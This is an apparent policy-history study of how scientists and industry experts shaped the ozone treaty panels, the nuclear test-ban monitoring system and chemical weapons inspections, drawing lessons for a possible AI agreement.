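Soon after the signing, aircraft measurements tied the hole to chlorine. On 15 March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. One of the two DuPont specialists, Mac McFarland, was the panel's only member from industry. Nine days later, DuPont committed to ending CFC production. It moved so quickly that the report must have had a lot to do with the timing. The company could respond within days because it had been preparing to leave the business since 1986. Falkner rightly points out, however, that the report did not prove the theory or prescribe a policy, and that most CFC users went on defending the 50% cut.

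Another problem with Haas's account is whom he counted as an expert. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* names fourteen members of his community, including Benedick and the head of the EPA. Ten of the fourteen worked in the United States. If the community includes the officials who made American policy, the claim that it influenced that policy is partly true by definition.

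### Industry engineers on a public panel

Once scientists had made the case for a phase-out, governments still needed to know how quickly industry could manage one. The Montreal Protocol required them to review its controls regularly with the help of expert panels. In late 1988 they began to set up four panels, covering atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology and economics panels merged in 1990 into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

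The organisers of the technology panel recruited most of its members from private companies that used CFCs. They set up a separate group for each use of the chemicals, such as refrigeration, solvents or foams, and asked it what particular replacements could achieve. The panel excluded the producers' experts until it had finished its first assessment, because negotiators distrusted the producers after years of obstruction.

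Engineers had several reasons to take part. Their employers already faced a 50% cut and needed replacements, and the groups brought together more skill than even a large firm had, with protection from antitrust law. Members also learned where the market was heading. Parson thinks the legal obligation to make the cut was crucial. When firms believed they could still block controls, they did not take part seriously and the reports were weak. Anyone who wants to copy the panel for AI would have to consider what might motivate firms in the same way.

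The organisers handled conflicts of interest through ground rules, professional standards and rivalry among members. They chose people who knew the same technology well enough to catch each other's exaggerations but whose employers had different interests. For instance, a firm selling a substitute would gain from a fast transition, while a firm that had to buy it would bear the cost of moving too soon. The panel could only advise governments, which made the decisions.

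In 1989 the panel reported that industry could reduce the five controlled CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. Ten years earlier, the two American studies had put the limit on US reductions at 25% or 50%. Technology had advanced in the meantime, so the difference was not entirely due to better advice. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to phase out those CFCs by 2000 and added methyl chloroform, an important solvent, to the list of controlled chemicals.

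Falkner points out that the main producers had accepted a phase-out before the panel reported, and that the panel confirmed what industry insiders already knew. But most governments were not insiders. The electronics industry's experience also suggests that the users' engineers knew things the producers did not. While chemical firms were still trying to replace the solvent CFC-113, companies such as AT&T found ways to clean circuit boards without it, or to avoid cleaning them at all. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

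Rivalry was probably a weaker check where producers and users wanted the same thing, as they did with HCFCs in refrigeration. In early 1989 the EPA assured American industry that it would try to protect the most widely used HCFC in the coming talks. The London agreement set only a voluntary goal of phasing out these chemicals by 2020 if possible and by 2040 at the latest. In 1995 the panel advised that a phase-out by 2015 was technically feasible but would cost too much, because existing equipment would last far longer. Governments chose 2020 and allowed supplies for servicing equipment for another ten years. Environmental groups complained that the decision served industry, and Falkner's argument about business power is most convincing on HCFCs.

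### What India and China won in London

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but India and China did not sign it. Industrialised countries consumed more than 80% of the world's CFCs, and developing countries saw no reason to pay for a problem they had not caused. But their own consumption was growing fast, and if India and China stayed outside the treaty, they could eventually undo much of what the others had achieved.

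In London the industrialised countries agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries meet the costs of the transition. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if India and China joined. Industrialised and developing countries received equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. India Environment Portal's *CFC phaseout timing sparks North South row* reports that developing countries also kept their ten extra years under the new timetable.

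India and China gained these terms mainly because of the size of their markets. Their leverage was the amount they might consume if they stayed out, so they did not have to win an argument about chemistry. Smaller countries benefited from the same bargain, although few could have obtained it alone. Developing countries got much less where technical knowledge itself was at stake. They wanted access to the substitutes, but governments rejected mandatory licensing, and the agreement promised to ease technology transfer without specifying how. DuPont and the other firms that owned the technology kept control of it.

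The fund did help governments build expertise at home. It pays for national ozone units, small offices that collect data on the chemicals, run import controls and prepare projects for funding. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, count 146 developing countries with such units, linked in regional networks. In 2015 the fund's committee set the minimum funding for each country's unit at $42,500 a year. That pays for someone who can answer a request for data, which most governments had failed to do in 1986, but not for an atmospheric research programme.

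Other arrangements partly make up for that gap. Each of the technology panel's specialist committees has had one chair from a developing country and one from an industrialised country. The treaty's secretariat had only six to eight programme officers when Bauer studied it (*The Ozone Secretariat*, 2007), but it gave governments technical advice, drafted decisions for them and paid for delegates from developing countries to attend meetings.

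Most of this help arrived after governments had settled the main terms, so it could not have helped anyone negotiate in Montreal. It may have mattered more later. By 2015 the Federated States of Micronesia, a Pacific country of about 100,000 people, had proposed extending the treaty to HFCs, which warm the climate but do not harm ozone. Canada, Mexico and the United States had made a similar proposal, and governments agreed to limit HFCs in 2016.

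## How did seismologists prepare the nuclear test ban?

The ozone negotiators depended on chemical companies for much of their information. In talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union were the best informed, but they kept most of their data secret. Seismologists from smaller countries still did much to design the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the United Nations adopted in 1996. They began this work in 1976, eighteen years before the treaty talks opened. An earlier group of experts had agreed on a design in less than eight weeks in 1958, but their agreement had collapsed by the end of 1959.

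### A network designed from one explosion

Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests alarmed the public in the 1950s, and the American, Soviet and British governments began to discuss a ban. Other countries can detect an atmospheric test from its debris, but a test deep underground may release none. They then have to rely on the vibrations it sends through the rock, which can look like those of a small earthquake.

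President Eisenhower proposed that scientists study the problem first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, but then agreed. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes a misunderstanding that followed. The Americans expected the experts to find out at their meeting whether a ban was feasible, while the Soviets treated the ban as settled and the meeting as a formality.

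The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. Specialists came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The three American delegates were scientists, and about a dozen physicists and seismologists advised them. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, but the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

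Seismologists had very little evidence because only one fully contained underground nuclear test had taken place, an American explosion called Rainier in September 1957. Its yield, or explosive energy, was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that nobody had detected Rainier more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska, although that recording showed many similar signals on the same day.

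The experts thought they could recognise an explosion by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should first move it down at some stations. The Soviet delegation proposed a network of 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events as small as one kiloton.

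William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of ten ships and 160 to 170 land posts with about ten seismometers each. He expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviets put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's plan, but they did not settle when an unexplained signal would lead to an inspection. The West wanted inspections to be automatic, while the Soviets preferred to let any member veto one.

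### How the agreement fell apart

In October 1958 the United States set off eight more underground explosions in Nevada, two of which produced useful seismic data. The data suggested that a test of a given yield shook the ground less than the experts had assumed. A five-kiloton test would therefore resemble a smaller earthquake than they had thought, and smaller earthquakes are far more common. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviets that Penney's network would reach its 90% target only for events of about 20 kilotons and above. The conference had estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the number would be between 700 and 3,000.

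Albert Latter, a physicist at the Rand Corporation, then worked out how a country might cheat on a test ban. A bomb packed tightly into rock permanently deforms the rock and sends out strong waves. If the bomb goes off inside a large enough cavity, the rock flexes and springs back. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, though a US government panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. When Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the idea in Geneva late in 1959, the Soviet scientists, as Bethe recalled, "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They accepted the theory but saw no proof that anyone could put it into practice.

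The Soviet delegation also refused to draw conclusions from the Nevada data, because the Americans had not used the seismometers specified in 1958. That objection was weak, but others were stronger. For example, the American averages included stations about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosions, where signals are naturally faint, and this lowered the estimated magnitudes. The scientists could not agree on a joint statement, so the Soviet, British and American delegations each wrote their own annex.

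The new estimates turned out to be less accurate than the old ones. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China could be mistaken for explosions, but by the early 1970s seismologists had concluded that the number was close to zero. They had stopped relying on the first movement of the ground, which was often impossible to read, and instead compared surface waves with waves that travel through the Earth's interior. When the interior waves are the same size, an earthquake's surface waves are about six times larger than an explosion's. Cavities also proved difficult to build. American engineers planned to spend $3.2 million on one for a test of just 0.1 kilotons, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction.

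The experts were too confident about their method in 1958 and too pessimistic in 1959, both times after generalising from one or two explosions. How many unexplained events a country can tolerate is also a political question, but Richards and Zavales think governments expected technical experts to answer it.

In 1963 the three governments banned tests everywhere except underground. Doubts about seismology helped to prevent a complete ban, but they were not the only obstacle. President Kennedy had asked for eight to ten inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev would accept two or three. Even if they had agreed on a number, the US Senate might have rejected a complete ban. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built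 Penney's network.

### A committee that outlasted the talks

The failure brought seismologists much more money. Before 1960 the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. By 1970 its new programme for detecting underground tests had spent about $450 million, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. The research did not depend on progress in the talks, because the United States needed to monitor Soviet tests either way.

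Some of this money went to Norway, where the geology is well suited to recording Soviet explosions. Under a 1968 agreement, the United States paid for a large seismic array there. A computer combines the signals from an array's instruments so that faint waves stand out from the noise. The agreement allowed Norway to share the data openly. A new Norwegian research centre, NORSAR, took charge of the array in 1970.

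The idea for a permanent committee came from Sweden. Experts had met occasionally at the disarmament conference in Geneva, most recently in July 1973. The Italian seismologist Rodolfo Console, who attended that meeting, recalls in *The GSE Story* (2025) that two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted experts to work together continuously, with a mandate from governments. The conference set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

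The Group's task was to specify an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events. It had to choose a network of existing or planned stations, find a way to send their data quickly, and design centres to process the data. Experts from 21 member states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Nigeria and Peru, took part in the first four sessions.

Swedes chaired the Group throughout its twenty years. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was its scientific secretary for the whole period and compiled its members' papers into reports, so Norway helped draft every report even though it was only an observer at the disarmament conference. In the mid-1990s the Norwegian foreign ministry paid NORSAR 0.8 million kroner a year for its work in the Group. The equipment cost far more, and the United States paid for much of it, including about six million kroner a year in the mid-1980s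 for a single small array.

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union held separate talks on a test ban from 1977 to 1980. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) attributes the talks' collapse to changes of government in London and Washington. Full negotiations did not start until 1994, but the Group kept meeting, usually twice a year. Its mandates required reports on a technical system, so governments could renew the mandates without deciding whether they wanted a ban. Members' own institutions, many of which already ran seismic stations for other purposes, paid for most of the work.

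Governments could still slow the Group down. The Soviet Union and its allies insisted on moving in small steps until July 1986, when the Soviet ambassador proposed much wider use of full digital recordings. Before that, the Group had planned to exchange mainly brief measurements of each signal.

### Three rehearsals

In the Group's first design, from 1978, analysts at each station would measure a signal's arrival time, strength and a few other features, then send the figures over the telecommunications network of the world's weather services. The Group tried out and revised its plans in three worldwide tests, each called GSETT.

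| Test | Dates | Participants | Data centres | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | Equipment and standardisation needed more work |
| GSETT-2 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra, Arlington | Too many data centres; inadequate software |
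| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations by the end, with 60 countries taking part | Arlington | Fewer primary stations than planned; heavy reliance on American money |

In the first test, participants exchanged only basic measurements. In the second, they also exchanged segments of the recordings, which let analysts refine their estimates of where an event had happened. Each of the four centres produced a list of events, and they took turns merging the lists. The Group concluded that a real monitoring system should have only one centre.

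The second test also showed that the software was not good enough for a larger network. The software had to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Older programs started with a guess at the location and looked for signals that fitted it. Ringdal and his colleague Tormod Kværna had developed an alternative in 1989. It lays a grid of points over the map and checks, for each point and moment, how many stations picked up a signal when one from an event there would have arrived. If enough stations did, the program reports an event. An American contractor extended this method to the whole globe for the third test.

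The third test was a working prototype. Its centre in Arlington had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year, which the United States paid. Scientists from other countries came to work there, and some later moved to the treaty's own data centre in Vienna. Ringdal and two colleagues mention few faults in this test, but two of the three had helped to run or plan it. The test seems to have fallen short of its August 1994 plan, which called for 58 primary stations. By Console's figures, 43 were contributing when the Arlington centre closed in 2000. Participation was voluntary, and each country had to fund its own part or persuade another to help.

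### Was the Soviet Union cheating?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. For years afterwards, Americans argued over whether the Soviets were breaking this limit. Foreigners could not measure a Soviet explosion at the test site, so analysts had to estimate its yield from its seismic magnitude.

Richards and Zavales give published formulas for typical explosions at the main American and Soviet test sites, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

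Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log<sub>10</sub> Y

Semipalatinsk (Kazakhstan): m = 4.45 + 0.75 log<sub>10</sub> Y

Suppose that instruments around the world record a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1. The Nevada formula gives:

log<sub>10</sub> Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, so Y ≈ 490 kilotons

The Semipalatinsk formula gives:

log<sub>10</sub> Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, so Y ≈ 160 kilotons

The first formula implies that the Soviet Union has tested a bomb more than three times the legal size, while the second puts the bomb close to the limit, well within the uncertainty of such estimates. The formulas differ because the geologically young rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the old, stable rock under Kazakhstan carries it more efficiently.

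The Nevada formula dates from 1981, but the one for Semipalatinsk appeared only in 1992, after the dispute was over. The United States knew the yields of its own tests and could calibrate its instruments against them. The Soviet Union kept its yields secret, so outsiders had no comparable check on its tests. A government without seismologists therefore had no means of judging an accusation of cheating made by a government with its own calibration.

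Even if Soviet scientists had published their figures, the argument might not have ended. In 1960 they set off 660 tons of TNT underground in what is now Kyrgyzstan and reported signals as strong as those of a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Latter did not accept the claim because they had given no details to confirm it. Later research suggests that the Soviet scientists were right.

By the 1980s American specialists understood that the two sites differed, but some explosions in the southern part of Semipalatinsk still looked well above 150 kilotons. In 1986 the American seismologist Otto Nuttli suggested estimating yields from another type of wave, Lg, which travels through the Earth's crust. NORSAR had digital recordings of these waves from about 4,000 kilometres away. Its scientists found that explosions in the south of the site produced unusually strong waves through the Earth's interior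 compared with their Lg waves. The method analysts had been using therefore exaggerated the yields of those tests.

In 1988 each superpower allowed the other to measure an explosion at its test site. The two explosions had similar yields, but one Norwegian array recorded a magnitude of 6.9 for the Soviet one and 5.1 for the American one. This gap overstates the general difference between the sites, because the ground under the array happened to focus waves from Kazakhstan. The Norwegian Lg measurement of the Soviet explosion, made with instruments the United States had paid for, was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit, and the controversy over Soviet compliance faded. Ringdal and colleagues are describing their own institute's success here, but the joint experiment did give both governments on-site measurements.

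### Scientists who went ahead of their governments

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the two countries' main test sites. By July, before the official experiment, American seismologists were recording near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk.

The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, so the visiting scientists studied earthquakes, background noise and how the local rock carried seismic waves. When testing resumed in 1987, the Soviet authorities had the instruments switched off during explosions. The project could not measure the yield of a Soviet weapon, but it showed that the Soviet government would let foreign scientists work near a secret site, after decades of treating inspection as a cover for espionage.

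The Soviet ambassador made his offer on digital recordings the same month the Americans started work. In May 1987 Soviet experts visited NORSAR, among them Viktor Mikhailov, who later became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Mikhail Gorbachev's new foreign policy probably explains all these changes, so it is hard to say how much the private project achieved by itself.

Adler's study of arms control experts gives such contacts a larger role. Adler argues that American strategists and scientists developed the main ideas of nuclear arms control in the late 1950s and early 1960s, before either superpower adopted them. Some of these experts advised or joined the US government, and Soviet scientists and officials encountered their ideas at private conferences and in negotiations. According to Adler, the two governments eventually shared enough of this thinking to agree on the 1972 treaty limiting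 missile defences.

In 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a private conference in London suggested monitoring nuclear tests with sealed, automatic seismic stations. Within months, the Soviet government took up the idea in the test ban talks and offered three sites. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the talks on the stations ended without agreement. The scientists had given the two governments a new proposal to negotiate, but could not get either side to accept the other's number of stations.

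The experts Adler describes changed what governments hoped to gain from arms control. The Group of Scientific Experts, by contrast, mostly worked on what a government could verify once it wanted a ban, so its results had little effect on testing until the Cold War ended.

### From the Group's plans to the treaty

In January 1994 the disarmament conference told its negotiators to take the Group's work into account. Group members presented their plans for the third test in March, and the negotiators saw that they could save money by transferring the test's data centre to the future treaty organisation. A team under the British scientist Peter Marshall, which included many members of the Group, then planned the monitoring network. Most of the network's 50 primary seismic stations came from the third test. The Group also proposed the auxiliary stations, which the negotiators changed only slightly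 before settling on 120.

Other monitoring methods had not been through the same preparation. Few countries had experience of detecting radioactive particles, underwater sound or low-frequency sound in the air, so the experts first had to agree on what these methods could do. They settled on 80 stations for radioactive particles, 11 for underwater sound and 60 for low-frequency sound. Negotiators also considered satellites but left them out, partly because of cost. The resulting International Monitoring System has 321 planned stations and 16 laboratories.

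Despite the seismologists' preparation, governments still disagreed about what the treaty should ban. According to ACRONYM, the United States wanted to allow nuclear tests with the force of up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Russia wanted a limit of at least 10 tons, and France reportedly wanted a limit of 100 to 300 tons. In August 1995, amid international protests at France's decision to resume testing, France and the United States accepted a ban on all nuclear explosions. Expert advice mattered here too, but it came from specialists with access to American weapons secrets. A panel of 14 had advised the US government that tests below a kiloton would do little to keep its weapons safe.

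The treaty leaves its members to judge whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. The International Data Centre in Vienna locates events and can screen out those that look natural, then sends its results and the raw data to national data centres, which advise their own governments. A country with few seismologists can therefore examine the same recordings as a nuclear power without building a global network.

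A government that receives the test ban treaty's monitoring data still needs someone who can interpret them. Ringdal and colleagues warn that this may be difficult for developing countries, especially if they want an on-site inspection. A government that requests one has to convince at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. NORSAR, which serves as Norway's national data centre, has staff on duty around the clock. It gave the Norwegian government details of North Korea's nuclear tests that the treaty's secretariat has no mandate to provide. It has also used Norwegian government money to help countries in Central Asia develop this expertise.

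### Thirty years without entry into force

India blocked agreement on the treaty in Geneva, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Negotiators chose states that took part in the conference and had nuclear reactors, to make sure every country with nuclear weapons would be bound. Requiring all 44 to ratify also allowed any one of them to hold up the treaty indefinitely.

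The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification. Latter's idea of muffling a test in an underground cavity was still part of the debate more than fifty years after he proposed it. In 2013, Corden described a US National Research Council study, which found that even a country using a cavity would have to keep its test below one kiloton to limit the risk of detection by the international system and other open networks to 10%.

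By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty. Tonga became the 179th to ratify it in July, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a notice from CTBTO, the organisation that runs the monitoring system. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) lists the nine required ratifications still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

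The monitoring system is about 90% complete and already operating. It detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The organisation has more than 300 staff and costs about $140 million a year, and the European Union warned in August that funding problems threatened its work (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026).

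In October 2025 President Trump announced plans to resume American nuclear tests. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. China denies testing. This time other governments could consult independent recordings, but *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, describes the evidence from the international system and other civilian networks as inconclusive. Inspectors might be able to settle the matter at the site, but the treaty does not allow inspections until it is in force, which would require both China and the United States to ratify it.

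## How did governments and industry write the chemical weapons inspections?

Diplomats who wanted to ban chemical weapons had to deal with thousands of private companies, whereas the seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban had worked mostly with government money and instruments. The companies owned the plants that inspectors would need to enter, and their engineers knew better than the diplomats what else the plants could make. An agreement on AI would raise a similar problem, because anyone checking it would probably have to examine systems inside private labs.

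### From pen ink to mustard gas

In a single step, a chemist can turn thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, into mustard agent, which damages the skin, eyes and lungs. Nearly all the ingredients of chemical weapons are dual-use, meaning that they also have lawful uses, in pesticides, medicines, plastics or paints. Ordinary commercial equipment can process them. Satellites are little help in detecting misuse, so inspectors have to go inside the plants. The United States alone had about 20,000 such plants, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a study for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1993).

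The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet. A ban that broad gives inspectors little idea where to look, so the treaty also sorts known chemicals into three lists, called schedules. A fourth category covers many other organic chemicals, because a plant that makes them may also be able to make weapons. Companies declare what they make to their own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

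| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Weapons agents and their last-stage ingredients | Possible agents and other key ingredients | Old agents and other ingredients | Chemicals on none of the schedules |
| Commercial use | Little or none | Low to moderate | High | High |
| Yearly amount that a company must report | 100 grams | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |
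| Notice of a routine inspection | 24 hours | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest routine inspection | Set for each site | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, so a company that makes more than a tonne of it in a year has to declare the plant. If it makes more than ten tonnes, it can expect inspectors.

Routine inspections check the plants that governments have declared. A member can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory that it finds suspicious. The Office of Technology Assessment expected few challenge inspections at commercial plants, because a government was unlikely to "waste" one on a place that inspectors already visited.

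### Why chemical companies joined the talks

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas during the First World War. It later lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons, and the United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Companies changed their minds during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced them that military work hurt their reputations. Karen Winzoski argues in the Nonproliferation Review (2011) that firms' wish to repair their image largely explains why they later refused to produce a new type of chemical weapon and helped negotiate the later ban on chemical weapons.

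The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a treaty banning chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made the weapons, so they had no sales to lose, and opposing a ban would have looked terrible. The association also thought it was better to help shape the treaty than to wait for governments to finish it. It set up a working group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met American officials regularly to discuss open questions in the talks.

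The companies also wanted to protect their exports, because the treaty restricts trade in the listed chemicals with states that stay outside it. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* records that while the Senate was considering ratification, the association's president warned that American firms stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales if the United States did not join.

### Practice inspections and the Canberra conference

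Few of the diplomats in Geneva knew what an inspector could learn from walking around a chemical plant, or what a company might lose by letting one in. To find out, governments held national trial inspections. Each government sent a mock team into a site on its own territory to test the draft rules, then reported the results to the other delegations. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where about 40 states negotiated the treaty, was still receiving these reports in June 1992, when Spain described a trial challenge inspection. Poland had submitted a paper that March on a method of collecting samples for laboratory analysis.

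The American chemical industry ran its own trials. According to FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, the CMA "test drove" the treaty in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. People on both sides of the American debate later cited such trials. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) argued that US government-sponsored trials had shown that companies could lose confidential information. The Office of Technology Assessment took this risk seriously but judged that companies could manage it with enough preparation. It also pointed out that competitors had many other ways to get companies' secrets.

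In September 1989 the Australian government brought diplomats and companies together in Canberra. About 400 delegates from more than 60 countries attended, including representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production. Chemical companies had previously disagreed about inspections, and investigators had linked the spread of chemical weapons to private sales that governments often could not control. At Canberra, trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to work with governments towards a global ban. An Australian industry delegate told the Los Angeles Times (*Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*) that the world's chemical industry had never made a joint statement before.

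The conference also produced an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators. Will Carpenter, who chaired the CMA's working group, said that its members had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty needed. He was not a neutral judge, but the Office of Technology Assessment also found that industry experts had helped shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants.

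### What the companies won and gave up

The companies got much of the protection they wanted for trade secrets. Inspectors have to give notice, stay for a limited time and, at most kinds of plant, come no more than twice a year. A government can negotiate the terms of inspection for a particular site in advance. Under what is called managed access, a company can cover sensitive equipment or keep inspectors out of certain areas, but it has to look for another way to answer their questions.

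In exchange, companies agreed to report each year on what they made, admit foreign inspectors to their premises, and accept limits on exports. Some inspectors would come from countries with competing firms. Large companies already had most of the reporting systems they needed. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the paperwork to be proportionately heavier for small firms, which had no seat in the CMA's working group. At a Senate hearing in April 1997, small business owners complained about the burden, while the CMA spoke in favour of the treaty.

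The large companies also asked governments to inspect more plants. Draft rules had concentrated on factories that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those factories were in Western countries. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections at every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. This would have spread the burden to competitors elsewhere and made it riskier for a state to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory.

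The US government liked the idea at first, but pressed for a narrower definition when it realised that routine inspectors might gain access to sensitive military sites that made or stored the listed chemicals. Some developing countries did the same to protect their young chemical industries. Negotiators eventually agreed to cover many more plants than before, though fewer than the companies had proposed. American diplomats often cited trade secrets as a reason for caution, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought that protecting national security secrets from inspectors had been a much greater problem in the talks.

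### Australia's draft and Finland's handbooks

Negotiators could also turn to chemists who worked for governments. After the Canberra conference, Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, sent a small team to Geneva that included an international lawyer and a scientific adviser, Robert Mathews. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* credits Mathews with drafting crucial technical annexes, including the schedules of chemicals and the means of revising them, and with helping to widen industry inspections. The account is itself Australian, but it does show that a country may need only a few people if one of them can turn chemistry into treaty text.

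In March 1992 Evans presented a complete draft of the convention to the conference. Delegations had been working on the treaty for about two decades, and Australia hoped a full text would help them finish by the end of the year. They finished on 3 September, and 130 states signed the following January, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). The end of the Cold War also helped speed up the agreement, as did Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, its threat to use them again in 1991, and negotiators' fear that governments would lose interest if they waited. Under those conditions a complete draft was very useful, because delegations could make their final trades over actual wording.

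Finland started much earlier and chose a narrower subject. In 1973, the chemist Jorma Miettinen began a project at the University of Helsinki on how to identify chemical weapons agents. A laboratory that finds a suspicious substance in soil or water has to separate it from the rest of the sample and prove what it is, and may also have to recognise what remains after an agent has broken down. Between 1977 and 1994 the Finns published 22 handbooks, known as the Blue Books, and distributed them at the Geneva talks, as VERIFIN's *Blue Book* recounts. The handbooks covered methods of analysis, reference data, databases and training.

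Finland was not yet a member of the conference, so it had no vote on the treaty, but its chemists gained influence over how inspectors would prove a violation. The last of the 22 handbooks collected recommended procedures. These were meant to guide laboratories that work for the OPCW or hope to, according to a foreword by the chair of the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board. In 1994 the project became a permanent institute, VERIFIN, funded mostly by the Finnish foreign ministry. It now serves as Finland's national authority under the treaty and trains chemists, particularly from developing countries. Other countries have joined in the work. University of Helsinki's *The Finnish Blue Book is a unique manual* reports that 30 laboratories and more than 100 authors and reviewers contributed to the manual's latest edition, published in 2023.

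Norway gained a similar position in seismology. Both countries steadily funded work on one technical problem for decades before governments had a treaty to sign. Neither country's experts could decide how intrusive inspections should be or which military sites to exempt.

### Which countries can test a sample?

When inspectors bring back a sample that needs outside analysis, the OPCW sends it to laboratories it has approved, or "designated". It does not reveal which ones it has used. Any member state can nominate a laboratory. To qualify, the laboratory needs accreditation from a recognised body and three As, or two As and a B, in three consecutive proficiency tests. It must then keep taking the tests, normally once a year, or risk losing its designation.

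In a proficiency test, every laboratory receives samples to which chemists have added undisclosed substances. The test that ran from April to August 2025 used seven such substances, including thiodiglycol. OPCW (2025) published the results for each laboratory. Only two of the 17 regular participants identified all seven with enough supporting data to earn an A.

Algeria's laboratory correctly identified six of the substances, as many as the two laboratories that received a B, but it received an F because it also reported a chemical that was not there. The rule is harsh but sensible, because a false positive could lead one government to accuse another of using poison gas. A Nigerian food and drug laboratory identified five and received a C, the same score and grade as designated laboratories in India, Japan and Poland. Morocco's laboratory also received a C, and South Africa's withdrew before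 the samples arrived.

By March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples in 24 countries, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). It had temporarily suspended four of them and would not send them samples. Fourteen of the 29 are in Europe, counting Russia's two, and eleven are in Asia. The United States has two, Australia has one, and Brazil has the only one in Latin America and the Caribbean. No African or Arab country has one.

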